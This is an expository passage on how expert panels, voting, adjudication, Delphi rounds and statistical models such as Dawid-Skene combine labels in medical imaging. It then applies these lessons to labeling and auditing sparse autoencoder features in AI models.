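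### Voting and discussion in diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage from photographs on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative (when fragile new vessels grow). Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared two ways of combining the grades that three retina specialists gave to 1,813 photographs:

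1. Each specialist graded every photograph alone.
2. The researchers recorded the majority grade.
3. The specialists reviewed every photograph on which they had disagreed, partly online and partly in live sessions, until all three agreed.

The grades from the last step, called adjudication, became the reference standard. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs. The table shows the share of moderate or worse disease that each method detected.

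| | Each doctor alone | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 88.1% |
| Ophthalmologists | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 83.8% |

Voting worked well because the doctors tended to miss different cases. If the ophthalmologists' misses had been independent, their majority would have caught about 85% of cases, which is close to the actual figure.

The majority vote still left errors. A specialist reviewed 193 grades on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the specialists' consensus. A missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, explained 69 of them. Another 39 involved artifacts such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists' grade was too severe.

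Adjudication also changed 113 of the specialists' own majority grades, making 97 more severe and 16 less severe. It found 25 cases of moderate or worse disease that their vote had missed, including 22 that the majority had graded as having no disease. Discussion can overturn a majority because a specialist who notices a small lesion can point it out to the others.

Some of the discussion was about definitions rather than overlooked lesions. The written scale didn't say clearly whether an eye with many hemorrhages was moderate or severe, so the specialists agreed on more precise rules than doctors normally use, though another panel might have chosen different ones.

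These results show how much adjudication changed the answers, but not how often the final answers were right. The specialists didn't review photographs they had agreed on from the start, so any mistake all three made counted as correct.

The measured gain from improving the AI model also depended on the reference standard. The model's area under the curve for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the adjudicated grades.

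Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, so Krause and colleagues used it for only 0.22% of the images for developing the model. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) tested a model on about 25,000 photographs from Thailand's screening program. To save time, specialists adjudicated only the photographs on which the model and the program's own grader disagreed about significant disease, plus a random 5% of those on which they agreed. Two specialists took turns revising their grades, each seeing the other's grade and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the photograph three times, a senior specialist decided.

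For the remaining photographs, the reference was the grade that the model and the program's grader agreed on. The random sample mattered because a person and a model can make the same mistake. The agreed grades matched the specialists' 96.3% of the time on whether an eye had moderate or worse disease.

### Do separate panels reach the same answer?

Panels can work online instead of meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person and four worked online, with each specialist reviewing the disputed images in turn. Weighted kappa between the in-person panel and each online panel ranged from 0.92 to 0.96. The two online panels whose form asked about individual signs of disease as well as the overall grade needed fewer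 rounds to agree.

Separate panels agreed much less about chest X-rays. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), two panels of three radiologists examined 1,100 X-rays for six findings. The radiologists first worked alone, then saw anonymous labels and comments from the others on their panel and could change their answers over two rounds. This resolved 88% of the disagreements within the panels.

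The two panels never communicated, so the researchers could check whether they reached the same answers. The table gives the agreement between the panels as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, positive if anyone saw it | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
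| Clouded area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion raised agreement between the two panels on fractures and fluid, but it had no effect on agreement about clouded areas or collapsed lungs and slightly lowered it for nodules. For one possible collapsed lung, one panel settled on yes and the other on no. These results suggest that discussion sometimes brought out real evidence, which should move both panels toward the same answer, and sometimes only made people conform, which unites each panel without making it agree more with the other.

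The reason for a disagreement seems to determine which method works best. When radiologists disagreed about a fracture, it was mostly because some of them had overlooked it, and they quickly accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. Counting a fracture whenever any of the three had seen it therefore worked as well as discussion and took no extra time. For fluid in the lungs, the readers disagreed about how much haze should count, and a lot of that disagreement remained after discussion. One panel was more inclined to report each type of finding except fractures, and discussion did not change that.

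A majority vote can also overrule a single reader who is right. Two radiologists initially judged one heart to be a normal size, and a vote at that point would have gone their way. The third, the only one who had measured the heart's width against the width of the chest, convinced them that it was enlarged.

### Second opinions on skin biopsies

Consulting a colleague is simpler than convening a panel. Piepkorn and colleagues estimated how much this would help with skin biopsies, using the 187 pathologists' readings from Elmore and colleagues' study. They simulated a second opinion by taking two pathologists' readings of the same slide. If the two readings disagreed, the researchers added a third and took the majority class, or the middle of the three if all differed. They repeated this for every possible combination of readers, about 11.6 million in all.

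| Who read the slides | Wrong class after one reading | Wrong class with second opinions |
|---|---|---|
| All pathologists | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| General pathologists only | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| A general pathologist, then skin specialists | 52.8% | 40.7% |
| Skin specialists only | 40.5% | 36.7% |

Using a specialist helped more than adding readers. A skin specialist working alone did as well as a general pathologist backed by two specialists, and much better than three general pathologists.

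Second opinions reduced errors only slightly for early melanoma. The error rate fell from 57.2% to 52.4% for thin invasive melanomas, and from 59.6% to 57.1% for the class that contains melanoma in situ and severely abnormal moles.

The pathologists probably gained less from voting than the ophthalmologists because they tended to misclassify the same slides. For thicker melanomas, a single pathologist chose the right class 72% of the time. Three pathologists with independent errors would have reached 81% by majority vote, but the simulation gave only 74%.

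Voting also can't correct a bias that the voters have in common. Second opinions halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were not severe enough stayed at about 42%. As a group, the pathologists leaned toward milder diagnoses than the reference panel did. Some of that difference may come from bias in the reference panel, since specialists themselves lean toward diagnosing melanoma.

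Second opinions raised the rate at which two readings of a slide matched by 9.5 percentage points, to 64.3%, while the error rate fell by only 3.1 points. Measuring agreement alone would therefore have greatly overstated their benefit.

Laboratories often require second opinions on suspected melanomas. In the simulation, limiting second opinions to slides first diagnosed as melanoma didn't reduce errors, because it couldn't catch melanomas that the first pathologist had called harmless. The pathologists wanted a second opinion for 43% of their readings. Getting one in those cases lowered the error rate to 45.5%, which was most of the reduction achieved by checking every slide.

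### What happens when researchers drop the disputed cases

Some cases remain in dispute no matter how many experts look at them. In a study by Egevad and colleagues, 23 prostate experts reached a two-thirds consensus on only 51 of 87 biopsies.

The other 36 biopsies have no agreed answer to score anyone against, but dropping them would exaggerate how much the experts agree, because selecting cases by agreement guarantees high agreement. If three raters flip coins to answer 100 yes-or-no questions, they will all give the same answer to about 25, and a study that keeps only those 25 will report perfect agreement. The prostate experts' weighted kappa was 0.67 on all the biopsies, 0.77 on the 51 with a consensus and 0.50 on the 36 without one.

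Dropping cases can also change how a model compares with people. Egevad and colleagues tested an AI system on the same biopsies. On the consensus cases, its kappa was 0.66, lower than any of the 23 experts'. On the disputed cases, its kappa was 0.53, which ranked it sixth out of 24.

*An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2023) compares an AI grading tool with individual pathologists and with their majority grade. On two sets of slides, the tool's weighted kappa with individual pathologists was 0.77 and 0.72. On slides where at least six of the 10 or 11 pathologists had chosen the same grade, its kappa with that grade was 0.90 and 0.86. The higher figures exclude 33% of the slides in one set and 23% in the other.

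They also use a different reference standard. A grade chosen by most of a group is less noisy than one pathologist's grade, so the tool's kappa would probably have risen somewhat even without dropping any slides. Scoring the tool against the most common grade on every slide would have shown how much of the increase came from dropping the hard ones.

Dropping even a modest share of cases for lack of consensus can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the cases that have a consensus and 50% of the others. If 51 of 87 cases have a consensus, as in the prostate study, the model is right on only 73% of all cases.

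Some studies report results only for labels the panel agreed on. In *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) had three cardiologists label 523 heart tracings and removed the labels the cardiologists couldn't agree on. The model then scored slightly higher than four other cardiologists (an average F1 of 0.68 against 0.64). The model and the four cardiologists were given the same test, so the comparison is fair for clear tracings, but it doesn't show which would do better on disputed ones.

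Researchers can keep the disputed cases by treating the correct answer as uncertain. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) used photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each ranked possible diagnoses. Earlier evaluations had reduced these rankings to one correct answer per photograph. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many answers that were plausible given the rankings and scored the model against all of them. They found that evaluations using a single answer had severely overestimated the model's performance.

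Stutz and colleagues also distinguish two causes of disagreement among dermatologists. The dermatologists may make mistakes, and more or better-trained raters would help with those. Or the photograph may not contain enough information to identify the condition, and adding raters can't fix that. It is hard to tell from the disagreement alone which cause is responsible.

### Anonymous rounds

While designing the system described in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues watched three technologists discuss face to face how to classify stages of sleep. The discussion sometimes favored whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert, and jokes about one another's grading style distracted the group. The researchers therefore hid the experts' identities in the online version.

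The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, applies the same idea more systematically. Experts answer a questionnaire separately. A facilitator summarizes their answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't know who said what, a junior expert can contradict a senior one, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. Piepkorn and colleagues' reference diagnoses came from a modified version of this method.

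The RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which is related to the Delphi method, is used to decide when a medical procedure is worth its risks. A panel, typically of nine experts, reads a review of the evidence. Each member privately rates the procedure for many kinds of patient, from 1 (the harms clearly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits clearly outweigh the harms). The members then meet, each with a sheet showing their own ratings and the anonymous spread of everyone else's, and rate everything again after discussion.

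The method classifies the procedure as appropriate for that kind of patient if the median rating is 7 or more, unless the panel disagrees. In a panel of nine, disagreement means at least three members chose 1 to 3 and at least three chose 7 to 9. Ratings of 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a median of 7, but the method classifies the procedure as uncertain. The panel therefore doesn't have to reach a consensus, and a user can see where it didn't.

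Critics say that anonymous rounds produce conformity rather than truth. In a 1991 review, Fred Woudenberg concluded that Delphi is very efficient at producing consensus, but largely through pressure to conform. Hiding names removes the influence of status, but the majority can still influence experts. An expert who learns that seven of eight colleagues chose another answer has in effect seen a suggested answer. The trial of second opinions on skin biopsies showed that even one colleague's diagnosis can sway a specialist.

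The final count doesn't show whether an expert changed an answer because of new evidence or gave in to the other panelists. Requiring a reason for each change would help distinguish the two. Schaekermann and colleagues' system similarly asks experts to tie their arguments to specific rules in the guidelines. Running two separate panels, as Duggan and colleagues did, is a stronger test, but it can't reveal a bias that both panels share.

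### Estimating each rater's accuracy without knowing the answers

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives more weight to better raters, even when nobody knows the right answers. They first applied it to ratings from five anesthetists who had sorted 45 patients into four categories of fitness for a general anesthetic.

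The method starts by treating the share of votes for each answer as the probability that it is right. Using these probabilities, it estimates how often each rater makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the probabilities, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. At each recalculation, the probability that the true answer for case *i* is *j* is

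$$P(t_i = j) \propto p_j \prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{j,\,x_{ik}}$$

where *p<sub>j</sub>* is how common category *j* is, *x<sub>ik</sub>* is rater *k*'s answer for the case, and π is the estimated probability that this rater gives that answer when *j* is true. Because the errors for each category have their own rates, the method can learn, for example, that one anesthetist is too quick to call patients unfit.

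A simplified example shows how researchers can work out experts' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose doctors A, B and C each judge whether 100 machine-written labels fit their features, and half of the labels do. A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and each doctor is as accurate on labels that fit as on labels that don't. The researchers see only how often the doctors agree, which is 66% for A and B, 66% for A and C, and 58% for B and C.

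If a doctor's accuracy is *a*, let *r* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two independent doctors then agree with probability

$$g_{AB} = \frac{1 + r_A r_B}{2}$$

Combining the three pairs gives

$$r_A^2 = \frac{(2g_{AB}-1)(2g_{AC}-1)}{2g_{BC}-1} = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{0.16} = 0.64$$

So *r<sub>A</sub>* is 0.8 (assuming A does better than guessing), which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and C.

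The researchers should therefore side with A when A disagrees with both B and C, even though a majority vote would go the other way. The odds in favor of A's answer are 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the combined odds for B and C's answer are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, so A has about a 62% chance of being right. Siding with A in these cases raises overall accuracy from 87% to 90%.

The calculation fails badly if B and C make the same mistakes. Suppose each is still right 70% of the time, but both read the same misleading suggestion beforehand and so agree with each other on 82% of the labels. Each still agrees with A on 66%.

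| | Independent errors | B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 labels | 57 labels |
| A disagrees with both B and C | 13 labels | 25 labels |
| B disagrees with both A and C | 21 labels | 9 labels |
| C disagrees with both A and B | 21 labels | 9 labels |
| Estimated accuracy of A (true value 90%) | 90% | 70% |
| Estimated accuracy of B and C (true value 70%) | 70% | 90% |

The method now reverses which doctors it treats as reliable. When B and C agree against A, it gives their answer a 97% probability of being correct, but they are right in only about 24% of these cases. Overall accuracy falls to 77%, which is worse than using A's answers alone.

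More labels or more computing wouldn't show the researchers which doctors to believe. The three doctors would produce the same pattern of answers if A really were right 70% of the time and B and C were independent and right 90% of the time. To tell, the researchers would need some labels they had verified in another way.

STAPLE, which Simon Warfield and colleagues published in 2004, does the same job for outlined regions, such as glands outlined by pathologists. It treats each pixel as a separate case and uses several experts' outlines to estimate the probability that the pixel belongs to the region. It also estimates how much of the true region each expert included and how much of the surrounding area each left out. If every expert draws the outline too wide, STAPLE's estimate will also be too wide.

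### Which methods suit feature labels

Voting and the Dawid-Skene method both need answers that researchers can count, but free-text labels rarely match word for word. One solution is to agree on a vocabulary first, as the GleasonXAI researchers did, with Delphi rounds to keep one expert's preferences from dominating it. Another is to collect candidate labels and have experts vote on them. The Dawid-Skene method also needs the same raters to judge many of the same features. In Kim and colleagues' study of Gemma-2-9b, most hand-labeled features had only one labeler, so those labels can't be used to compare raters.

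Adjudication suits free-text labels better, because experts can exchange observations and write a label together. It would probably help most when one expert has noticed something the others overlooked, such as the insulin missing from the label "Severe Metabolic Acidosis". It would help less with "Cardiogenic Shock", because discussion can't supply evidence of what caused the shock. Experts could use an anonymous online form, similar to those that sped up the eye panels, to describe what all the examples have in common before they propose a name.

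Adjudicating every feature in a dictionary of 49,152 features would be far too slow. Researchers could adjudicate only the features that two labelers disagree on or that a labeler asks for help with. But labelers don't ask for help with mistakes they haven't noticed, and two of them can agree on a wrong label, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. It is therefore worth also adjudicating a random sample of the features that everyone agreed on, as in the Thai study.

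Features without an agreed label should stay in the published results, marked as uncertain. Removing them would make the labeling process look more reliable than it is. It could also hide the features an auditor most needs to see, because experts may disagree about features that mix several concepts or respond to something they have no word for.

Doctors can sometimes check a panel's diagnosis against a later biopsy or the course of the patient's illness. No later event will show what a feature means, but researchers can run the model on new inputs. If two experts propose different labels, researchers can test which one better predicts when the feature is active, so a label that only one expert suggested can prove more accurate than one that nine preferred. Researchers could also use features with tested labels as known answers to detect errors that experts share. The test can't settle a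 dispute between two labels that predict the feature's activity equally well. Those labels may still suggest different things to an auditor, so experts would have to choose between them on other grounds.

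## Estimating label error and designing checks around it

Researchers can measure a label's error by testing it on the model, but testing every label takes a lot of resources, and many studies report only how often experts agreed. Researchers can use agreement rates to estimate a rough minimum for how often experts are wrong and how many experts are needed to average out the noise. Agreement rates don't reveal errors that experts share, so a labeling procedure also needs checks that would fail if all the experts made the same mistake.

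### From agreement to error

Suppose two experts judge whether each label is good enough, and each is wrong at rate *e*. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of labels they disagree on is

$$d = 2e(1-e)$$

In Yeo and colleagues' study, the average pair of intensive-care doctors disagreed on between 19% and 31% of labels when judging whether each deserved at least a 4. This implies each doctor was wrong about 11% to 19% of the time. The true rate is higher if the doctors sometimes made the same mistake, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

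For scores on a scale, researchers usually work with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the labels rather than from noise. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability *R* of the average of *k* raters when a single rater's reliability is *r*:

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{R\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-R)}$$

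The table applies it to the intensive-care doctors, using weighted kappa as an estimate of *r*. The target of 0.8 is a common convention and has not been derived for feature labels.

| Single-rater reliability | Where the value comes from | Reliability of four doctors' average | Doctors needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | Best-matched pair | 0.78 | 5 |
| 0.30 | Assumed typical pair | 0.63 | 10 |
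| 0.11 | Worst-matched pair | 0.33 | 33 |

The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that new raters would score a similar mix of labels. The last assumption matters because most of the 30 labels were at least decent, which lowers kappa, so a set with more bad labels would probably need fewer doctors.

Recruiting ten doctors per label is rarely realistic, but better instructions may improve reliability as much. If a rule for scoring overly specific labels, such as "Cardiogenic Shock", raised reliability from 0.30 to 0.47, it would halve the number of doctors needed.

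Averaging also doesn't remove bias that the doctors share. Suppose 20% of the variation in one doctor's scores reflects how accurate the label is, 10% reflects how fluent it sounds, and all doctors share both effects but nothing else. The average of ten doctors' scores would then have a reliability of 0.81, but accuracy would explain only 54% of its variation. With a thousand doctors, reliability would be almost 1, and accuracy would still explain only 67%.

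### What label error does to an audit

When few features are harmful, false alarms can outnumber correct flags in an audit, just as they can outnumber correct predictions about a rarely active feature. In a hypothetical audit of a model with 2,000 features, 20 are harmful because they respond to something the model shouldn't rely on, such as scanner marks. An expert reads the evidence for every feature, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of the expert's 115 flags, 16 are correct and 99 are false.

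| Flag a feature if | Harmful features flagged, out of 20 | Harmless features flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert flags it | 16 | 99 | 14% |
| Two experts both flag it, with independent errors | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Two experts both flag it, with shared errors | 14 | 50 | 23% |
| Either of two experts flags it, with independent errors | 19 | 193 | 9% |

Requiring two independent experts to agree gives about 13 correct flags out of 18, but most of this large improvement disappears if the experts make the same mistakes. The third row shows the result if each expert repeats half of the other's false flags and 90% of the other's correct ones, which could easily happen if both looked at the same misleading examples.

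Requiring agreement also means missing about seven harmful features instead of four. In a safety audit, those extra misses may matter more than the false flags avoided, because someone can investigate a false flag, but nobody looks again at a feature that wasn't flagged. It would often be better to let one expert flag features freely and then test the flagged ones on the model. The test is likely to go wrong for different reasons than the expert, so its errors should be less correlated with the expert's than those of a second expert with the same training and examples.

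### Testing more than the strongest examples

In the usual test, raters see a feature's strongest examples and judge whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy case to show why this checks only part of a label. In it, a unit is active on pets, and the data are six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap (shared pictures divided by all pictures covered by either) |
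|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raters who see only pictures that activate a feature are measuring the label's recall. If the feature responds to pets, "animal" fits those pictures as well as "pet" does. To notice that "animal" is too broad, raters would also have to see an animal that doesn't activate the feature, such as a bear.

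The same paper tests 18 metrics for scoring labels. It takes a correct concept and either deletes half of its occurrences in the data or adds false ones. A sound metric should drop in both cases. Only five pass, including F1 and correlation. The area under the curve, which several of the medical studies report, fails. Suppose a feature is active on 20 of 1,000 texts and its label fits those 20 plus 20 others. Half of the label's positive predictions are wrong, and F1 drops to 0.67, but the area under the curve is still 0.99 because 20 false alarms are few compared with 980 inactive texts.

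Measuring the whole label is expensive because someone has to decide whether the concept is present in every input. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers found a way to do it cheaply with lay raters recruited online. Each rater saw a label and 15 photographs and picked the ones that contained the concept. Raters didn't see how active the unit was. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the unit's activity and the presence of the concept:

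$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s_a}\cdot\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{s_c}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's activity on photograph *i*, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated probability that the photograph contains the concept, and *s<sub>a</sub>* and *s<sub>c</sub>* are their standard deviations. One label would have cost about $600 with three raters for each of the 50,000 photographs in the collection.

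A small random sample doesn't solve the problem. If a concept appears in one photograph in a thousand, a random sample of 90 has only about a 9% chance of including it.

Importance sampling fixes this by choosing informative photographs more often and then correcting for the choice. If *p* is the probability of choosing a photograph at random and *q* is the probability actually used, then

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{P}[h] = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\frac{p}{q}\,h\right]$$

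A photograph that is 50 times more likely to be chosen counts for a fiftieth as much. It is best to choose photographs where *h* is far from zero, typically because the unit is very active and the concept is present. Nobody knows in advance which photographs contain the concept, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, an AI model that scores how well a text matches an image. This method needed about 30 times fewer photographs for the same accuracy. Choosing photographs by the unit's activity alone worked less well but was still much better than choosing at random.

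The remaining problem was that raters made mistakes on about 13% of photographs. For a rare concept, that produces far more false sightings than real ones. The researchers therefore combined each photograph's ratings using Bayes' rule. If *y* raters say yes and *n* say no, the odds that the concept is present are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.87}{0.13}\right)^{y-n}$$

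If only 1% of photographs contain the concept, two raters who both say yes raise the probability that it is present to 31%, but a majority vote would count it as present. If the starting probability is 50%, the same two answers raise it to 98%.

This method needed about a fifth as many ratings as voting, but only when SigLIP supplied a separate starting probability for each photograph. When every photograph started at 1%, the method did about as well as a majority vote, so the reduction came mostly from SigLIP's probabilities. These can outweigh the raters' judgments. A starting probability could be as low as 0.1%, in which case three raters who all say yes raise it to only 23%.

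With both methods, 2 raters and 90 photographs were enough for each label, at a cost of $0.72. Oikarinen and colleagues scored labels from five automatic methods for 100 units in each of two image models. The best method's labels had an average correlation of only 0.19 with the units' activity. Methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because, the researchers believe, their labels fit the strongest examples too closely. These were ordinary units, and sparse autoencoder features may be easier to label.

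### What changes when the raters are doctors

The question put to raters should transfer well. "Does this slide contain cribriform glands?" is closer to a pathologist's daily work than "How well does this label fit the feature?" Pathologists who don't know how active the feature was also can't be swayed by its activity.

The error model probably won't transfer to medical labels. Its 13% error rate comes from five units with clear concepts such as lizards, and the method assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every photograph and independent between raters. Doctors' mistakes, however, cluster on borderline cases. When two pathologists both call a slide atypia, their agreement is weaker evidence than the method assumes, because the same features of the slide may have misled both. Researchers would need to estimate a separate error rate for each concept, using cases with a trusted reference.

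Finding a substitute for SigLIP is also difficult. SigLIP was trained on a huge number of everyday photographs, but no equally dependable model exists for, say, 48 hours of intensive-care measurements. A medical AI model could supply the starting probabilities, but if a similar model wrote the label, both might make the same mistakes. Choosing cases by activity alone and giving each the same starting probability would then be safer, though more expensive.

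The biggest difference between using lay raters and using doctors is cost. A lay rater's judgment of one photograph cost less than half a cent. If a doctor needs 30 seconds per case, two doctors judging 90 cases each would spend a combined hour and a half on a single label. That is practical for the features an auditor cares about most, but not for every feature in a dictionary.

### Controls that show what approval is worth

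When experts only rate labels, researchers need to know how often they approve wrong ones. Planting wrong labels among the real ones would measure this. If experts approve a share *A* of the real labels, a share *f* of the planted wrong ones, and a share *s* of labels known to be right, the share of real labels that are right is

$$p = \frac{A - f}{s - f}$$

The intensive-care doctors approved about 78% of the labels on average, giving them a 4 or 5. Suppose they approved 95% of the correct labels. Then about 78% of the labels were right if the doctors approved 20% of the wrong ones, but only about a third were right if they approved 70%. The study included no deliberately wrong labels to measure how often the doctors would approve them, so either figure is possible.

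Wrong labels planted to test experts have to resemble real mistakes. A label from an unrelated feature is too easy to reject, so it is better to use the label of a similar feature or a broadened version of the correct label. Nobody seems to have tested experts on feature labels this way. The closest published test, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, corrupted labels to check scoring formulas rather than people.

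To check whether a feature has any meaning to label, researchers can build some of the example sets shown to experts from random directions in the model's activity, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for BERT, and count how often experts still report a pattern. Sets of unrelated examples are a weaker control, because examples from a random direction often resemble one another.

Showing experts some items twice measures how consistent each expert is. If an expert's second answer differs from the first about as often as two experts differ from each other, more training or clearer examples may help. If experts are individually consistent but disagree with one another, they are probably using different definitions, which they could resolve through discussion. About 100 repeats measure self-agreement to within 10 percentage points, and 30 measure it to within about 17. Studies of pathologists have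 used repeats for years, but none of the feature studies covered here reports any.

The most demanding control uses features from a network that has learned nothing, such as the randomized language models Heap and colleagues tested. At the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters, the machine-written labels for these networks scored about as well as those for the trained model, but the scores differed more at smaller sizes. When the researchers instead fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, scores fell to about chance. The randomized networks may preserve patterns already in the text or add structure of their own. The researchers found some evidence for both explanations and left open which matters more.

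In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than features in earlier layers. This pattern didn't appear in the randomized networks. A study could therefore record how abstract each label is as well as how accurate it is.

The same control worked much better on proteins. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) studied ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. With the model's weights shuffled, none of its features matched a biological concept such as a binding site, but hundreds still matched individual amino acids, the units of its input. For a tissue model, the equivalent of an amino acid might be a color or a texture. If doctors approve labels like "pink fibrous tissue" as often for an untrained network as for a trained one, their approval is little evidence of what the model has learned.

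### Features that change from one training run to the next

A label can be accurate and still describe a feature that wouldn't appear if the autoencoder were trained again. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between two runs if its encoder and decoder weights both had the same best match in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). They found 30% overlap in one model and 42% between two runs in a smaller model. Even when they compared nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

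Unshared features aren't always hard to label. One responded to abbreviated names of places and institutions in legal citations, and its label scored 0.85 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict the feature's activity. Its best match in the other run responded to punctuation. An expert could not have told from the examples that the feature was specific to one run.

An autoencoder's features become more stable with more training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup, only 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the autoencoders trained on the least data reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on the most, and their labels sometimes scored higher in automatic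 tests. A labeler could not have told from either measure that most of the features were unstable.

It isn't clear how much this matters for audits. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that unstable features each contribute little to the model's predictions and often respond to rare surface details of the text. They also tend to lie in regions of the model's activity that reappear from run to run, though each run divides those regions into different features. Models of heart tracings show a similar pattern. In *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026), matched features from different runs had an average similarity of 0.29 to 0.38 across six models, while the overlap between the regions they covered was 0.70 to 0.78. It may make more sense to label such features as a group than individually.

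Rare features are a bigger worry. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and checked how many of them four autoencoder designs found. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, even though these designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. The best design recovered 43%. Real models may differ, but an auditor who finds no feature for a rare hazard can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

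### Matching features to databases and measurements

Researchers can avoid new expert judgments by comparing features with existing information. Simon and Zou matched ESM-2's features to 433 concepts in Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. They chose matches on one half of the proteins and kept those that also had an F1 above 0.5 on the other half. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts.

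One feature is active at two positions in every example of a certain protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long, and nowhere else. Its recall would be 0.011 if every position were counted separately, because it covers so little of the region. The researchers instead counted a region as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. This rule is sensible for finding regions, but it lets a feature get the name of a whole region while responding to only a small part of it.

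Curated databases contain errors too. One protein strongly activated a feature for a pattern called the Nudix box, which Swiss-Prot didn't list for that protein but another database did. A strict comparison with Swiss-Prot would have counted the activation as a false positive.

The main limit is coverage, since Swiss-Prot's concepts provided labels for less than 20% of the features across layers. A language model described many of the others fairly well. For 1,200 features, the median correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity was 0.72, and the correlation barely depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot. Many features without a database match therefore respond to something describable, and experts' time is probably best spent on these.

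Heart tracings are well suited to matching because software already measures their intervals and rates. *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026) matched 8,192 features to diagnoses and measurements. The best single feature for each diagnosis had an average area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the model's 768 original units. Part of that gap may come from choosing among ten times as many candidates.

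A language model also wrote descriptions for 1,000 of the features, and the activity it predicted from those descriptions had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with the real activity. Duan and colleagues had first removed features that were rare, weak or otherwise hard to test, which left 2,991 of the 8,192, so the result doesn't apply to most of the features. They acknowledge that current knowledge of cardiology limits what they can name.

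*ECG-InterpBench* is stricter about choosing matches. For each of 49 measurements, Duan picked the best feature on training data and then tested that feature on new patients. The average correlation was between 0.27 and 0.35, depending on the model. Features from random dictionaries scored only 0.03 to 0.09 lower. The benchmark counts a measurement as covered if the correlation reaches 0.20. That threshold is reasonable for comparing models but far too low for naming a feature, since a correlation of 0.20 explains only 4% of the variation.

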